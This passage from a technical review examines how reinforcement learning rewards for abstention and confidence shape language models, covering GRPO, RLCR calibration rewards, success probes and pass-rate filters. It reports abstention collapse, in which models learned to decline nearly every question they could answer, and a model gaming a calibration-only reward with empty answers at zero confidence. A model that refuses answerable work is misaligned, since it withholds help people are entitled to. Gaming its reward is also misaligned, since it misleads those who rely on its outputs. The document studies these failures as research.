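GRPO also distorts the confidence threshold for answering. When the model rarely answers, most groups contain at most one answer. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The threshold is then one half, whatever the developer intended.

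### The collapse in a real model

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. For 80% of the training questions, the model's accuracy was between 15% and 35%, and for the other 20% it was at least 90%. At typical accuracies of 25% and 95%, the expected reward for answering is −3.1 in the first group and +0.7 in the second, which averages to about −2.4 over all the training questions.

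The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and restricted its first token to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

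A model with 7 billion parameters started out more cautious, with a median probability of answering of about 56%. In a single run, it also collapsed within ten steps to almost never answering. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again. By the end, its median probability had risen to 100%, but the mean was only 65%.

The experiment used a separate first token for the decision. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals that come after reasoning, where a model might work through a problem and then write "I don't know".

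### What the filter does to the average

The first condition depends on the training pool, so a pass-rate filter can change it. This is an inference from the analysis of Che and colleagues, who didn't test such a filter.

Suppose λ is 1, half the problems have p = 0, and the other half have p = 0.6. The pool's average is 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, and answering everything earns −0.4 per problem, so a collapse is possible. Without the never-solved half, the average is 0.6 and answering everything earns +0.2, so the condition for collapse no longer holds. But declining is then no longer the better choice on any problem, so the reward can't teach the model to decline.

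The filter is easier to defend when the pool is more varied. Suppose half the problems have p = 0, a quarter have p = 0.3 and a quarter have p = 0.9. The average is again 0.3 before filtering and 0.6 after. This time the remaining pool includes problems that the model should decline, because p = 0.3 is below the threshold. A filter with eight attempts per problem would keep about 94% of the problems with p = 0.3.

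The protection disappears if the penalty is larger. At λ = 3, the threshold is 75%, so an average of 60% is too low again. It also disappears if the filter removes many easy problems. INTELLECT-2 keeps problems solved one to four times in eight, so the measured average can't exceed 50%. At λ = 1, answering everything would break even at best when training starts. If the original pool contained many easy problems, that filter could make a collapse more likely than it would be with no filter.

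Dropping groups during training may not help either. Che and colleagues proved that discarding groups with equal rewards doesn't change the expected push toward refusal per generated rollout, because those groups contribute nothing to it. The proof covers filters on reward variance but not *DAPO*'s rule, which also drops groups that contain only a mix of wrong answers and abstentions.

The control run that comes closest to testing the effect of removing hard problems kept the low-accuracy questions in training but switched off their reward signal. The model's median probability of answering the 500 questions then stayed at 100% in all three runs, so the hard questions did cause the collapse. But the model solved the hard questions 15% to 35% of the time, and a filter that removes only never-solved problems would have kept most of them. The measurement also covers only questions the model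 can answer, so it doesn't show whether the control run still declined any hard ones.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model must answer every question and also give a confidence c, its estimated chance of being right. After training, the developer sets a threshold and withholds any answer whose confidence is below it.

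A proper scoring rule scores such estimates so that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.20 for reporting 0%, and 0.65 for reporting 90%.

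The Brier score isn't enough by itself, because a model can also score well by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correctness with weight α:

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

They show that α must be greater than 1 for the model to always gain from improving its accuracy. For a model that reports its true chance p, the expected reward is 1 + (α − 1)p + p². Raising p from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 to the reward at α = 1, but about 0.01 at α = 2. The weight α therefore matters most on never-solved problems, where the model has to improve from close to zero.

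In their experiments, α was 2 and a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state. The smaller model had answered almost nothing under the penalty. With confidence training and a threshold of 82%, the share of high-accuracy questions it answered rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model ended up answering 98%, with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05, again in a single run.

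### Earlier results with a Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model this way, with α equal to 1. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 separately on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

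The table compares RLCR with a binary reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. The last column covers question types the model didn't train on.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
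| Mathematics, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36 with a binary reward and 0.23 with RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks, an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large.

When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) tries to prevent this shortcut partly by giving a bonus for correct answers to questions that the model previously always got wrong. That bonus requires keeping never-solved problems in the training pool.

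As Damani and colleagues note, rewarding abstention can also suppress exploration on hard problems. A model that must always answer keeps attempting them.

These results don't show that the method works when never-solved problems have been filtered out. The mathematics problems were selected because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had solved them between 0% and 70% of the time, which excluded easy problems but kept any the model had never solved. For a third of the HotpotQA questions, the researchers had removed both paragraphs needed for the answer. The model being trained therefore saw plenty of questions on which low confidence was correct.

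### What all-wrong groups teach about confidence

When the reward also scores the model's stated confidence, a group with no correct answers can still produce an update. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, four with a stated confidence of 90% and four with 20%. RLCR's reward is −0.81 for each high-confidence answer and −0.04 for each low-confidence one. Subtracting the group's mean gives them advantages of −0.385 and +0.385, so the model learns to report lower confidence on this problem. *DAPO*'s filter would discard the group because all its answers are wrong.

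The filter also distorts the confidence a model learns from the remaining groups. If the true chance of success is 5%, groups of eight with at least one correct answer have an average pass rate of about 15%. If it is 95%, groups with at least one failure average about 85%. A model trained only on mixed groups would learn estimates that are too close to 50%. With a threshold of 50%, this wouldn't change which answers to withhold, but it would make the stated percentages misleading. An offline filter causes less distortion, because new rollouts on the problems it keeps still include all-wrong and all-correct groups.

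### Does confidence carry over to much harder problems?

A filtered pool can still teach low confidence. If the model solves some of the remaining problems one time in eight, it should learn to report about 12% confidence on them. It would then only need to recognize that a never-solved problem is at least as hard as these. Reporting 12% when the true chance is 0% is a small error, and the model would still decline to answer under almost any confidence threshold.

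The danger is that the model won't recognize when a problem is too hard for it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the hard-easy effect, a pattern known from research on people, in which overconfidence grows with difficulty because confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that all twelve language models it tested were more overconfident on a hard set of tasks than on a standard set. On average, their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the standard set and about 42 on the hard set. These results cover hard tasks in general and don't show how models behave after calibration training on a filtered pool.

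*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a change in difficulty more directly by using one group of examples to set the threshold for answering, then applying it to another group. The system declined every hard example when the threshold was set on easy ones, and virtually every easy example when it was set on hard ones. The paper concludes that correct calibration requires examples of the target difficulty. However, it notes that part of the result follows from the setup, because the same score defined difficulty and decided whether to answer.

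Confidence reports can also be too coarse to separate hard problems from impossible ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence tends to cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after RLCR training. It found the same with DCPO, the method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which trains reasoning and confidence separately. DCPO improved calibration for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B with little or no loss of accuracy, so clustered reports can still be better calibrated than untrained ones.

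The clustering may have the same cause as the missing first abstention, since a model that never outputs "5%" can't be rewarded for it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first fine-tunes the model to match its confidence to its accuracy, then applies RLCR. This reduced the clustering and improved the calibration of a small Gemma model on benchmarks of every difficulty tested.

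### Stopping partway through a solution

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add a separate predictor of success. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Knowing When to Quit: A Principled Framework for Dynamic Abstention in LLM Reasoning* (not the paper by Guan and colleagues with the same main title). Their predictor, called a probe, is a small neural network that reads the model's internal state after every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct.

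To train the probe, Davidov and colleagues generate complete solutions, check the final answers, and label every point in a solution by whether its final answer was correct. When the model later works on a new problem, the system stops and abstains as soon as the probe's estimate of the chance of success falls below a threshold. If abstaining is worth 0.2, for example, the system stops when the estimate falls below 20%. They proved that with perfect estimates, this rule never does worse on average than letting the model finish every solution.

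They tested the method on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows how accurate the system's OlympiadBench answers were when it abstained on 90% of attempts. The fixed-point methods decide whether to abstain, either before the model starts or after its first 100 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy when it answers everything | Best fixed-point method | Stopping at any point |
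|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Waiting to see part of the solution before declining clearly helped. This used more tokens than declining before the model started, but on average the system stopped in the first half of the solution. At a 90% abstention rate, it saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as a method that declined from the question alone.

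Davidov and colleagues also provide the most encouraging test of transfer to harder problems. They trained the probe on GSM8K, where the models were right 87% to 88% of the time, and used it on OlympiadBench without retraining. It did nearly as well as a probe trained on OlympiadBench. The internal signs of a failing solution may therefore be similar for easy and hard problems.

This supports keeping the filter, but with two limits. The test measures how well the probe ranks attempts by how promising they are, so an estimate of 5% might not mean a 5% chance of success. Also, nobody removed the never-solved problems from GSM8K, although there are probably few of them for a model this accurate.

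### Withholding answers after accuracy training

The probe can also judge finished answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a probe this way after ordinary reinforcement learning, a method they call TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). They first train a model using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". They then fit a probe to the trained model's internal state and withhold answers with low estimated confidence.

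A model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so the researchers adjusted the TAPS threshold for each comparison until TAPS and the abstention-trained model answered the same share. They compared TAPS with TruthRL, with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions outside its knowledge, and with UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts its rewards during training. The table gives error rates among answered questions, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

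| Method that trains abstention | Its error rate | Probe on the untrained model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS made fewer errors than R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL was small. Against three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all the advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, TAPS did slightly worse on average.

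TruthRL beats using a good estimator, which checks how far repeated answers agree in meaning, to decide when to withhold the starting model's answers. The two methods were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline. The starting model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions declined by TruthRL and 84.6% of those declined using the estimator. TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also achieve.

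With TAPS, the developer can change how often the system answers by moving the threshold. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to +0.5 changed the share of questions it answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The reward had a much larger effect in other experiments, so the size of the effect may depend on the data and the training setup.

Accuracy training can make confidence harder to estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it often weakened signals such as the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Fitting a new probe after training largely avoided this problem. The results are for short factual questions, so they don't show that the method would work as well on long mathematical solutions.

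TAPS suggests a practical way to keep the filter, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. The developer could leave the never-solved problems out of reinforcement learning but include them when fitting the probe, which learns from failures as well as successes and so can use groups of attempts that are all wrong. The graded attempts from an offline filter won't do, because they come from the model before training and the probe needs new ones from the finished model. Generating these takes some extra rollouts but no further updates to the model. The developer would still have to check the stored answers, because a wrong one would train the probe to rate a correct solution as likely wrong.
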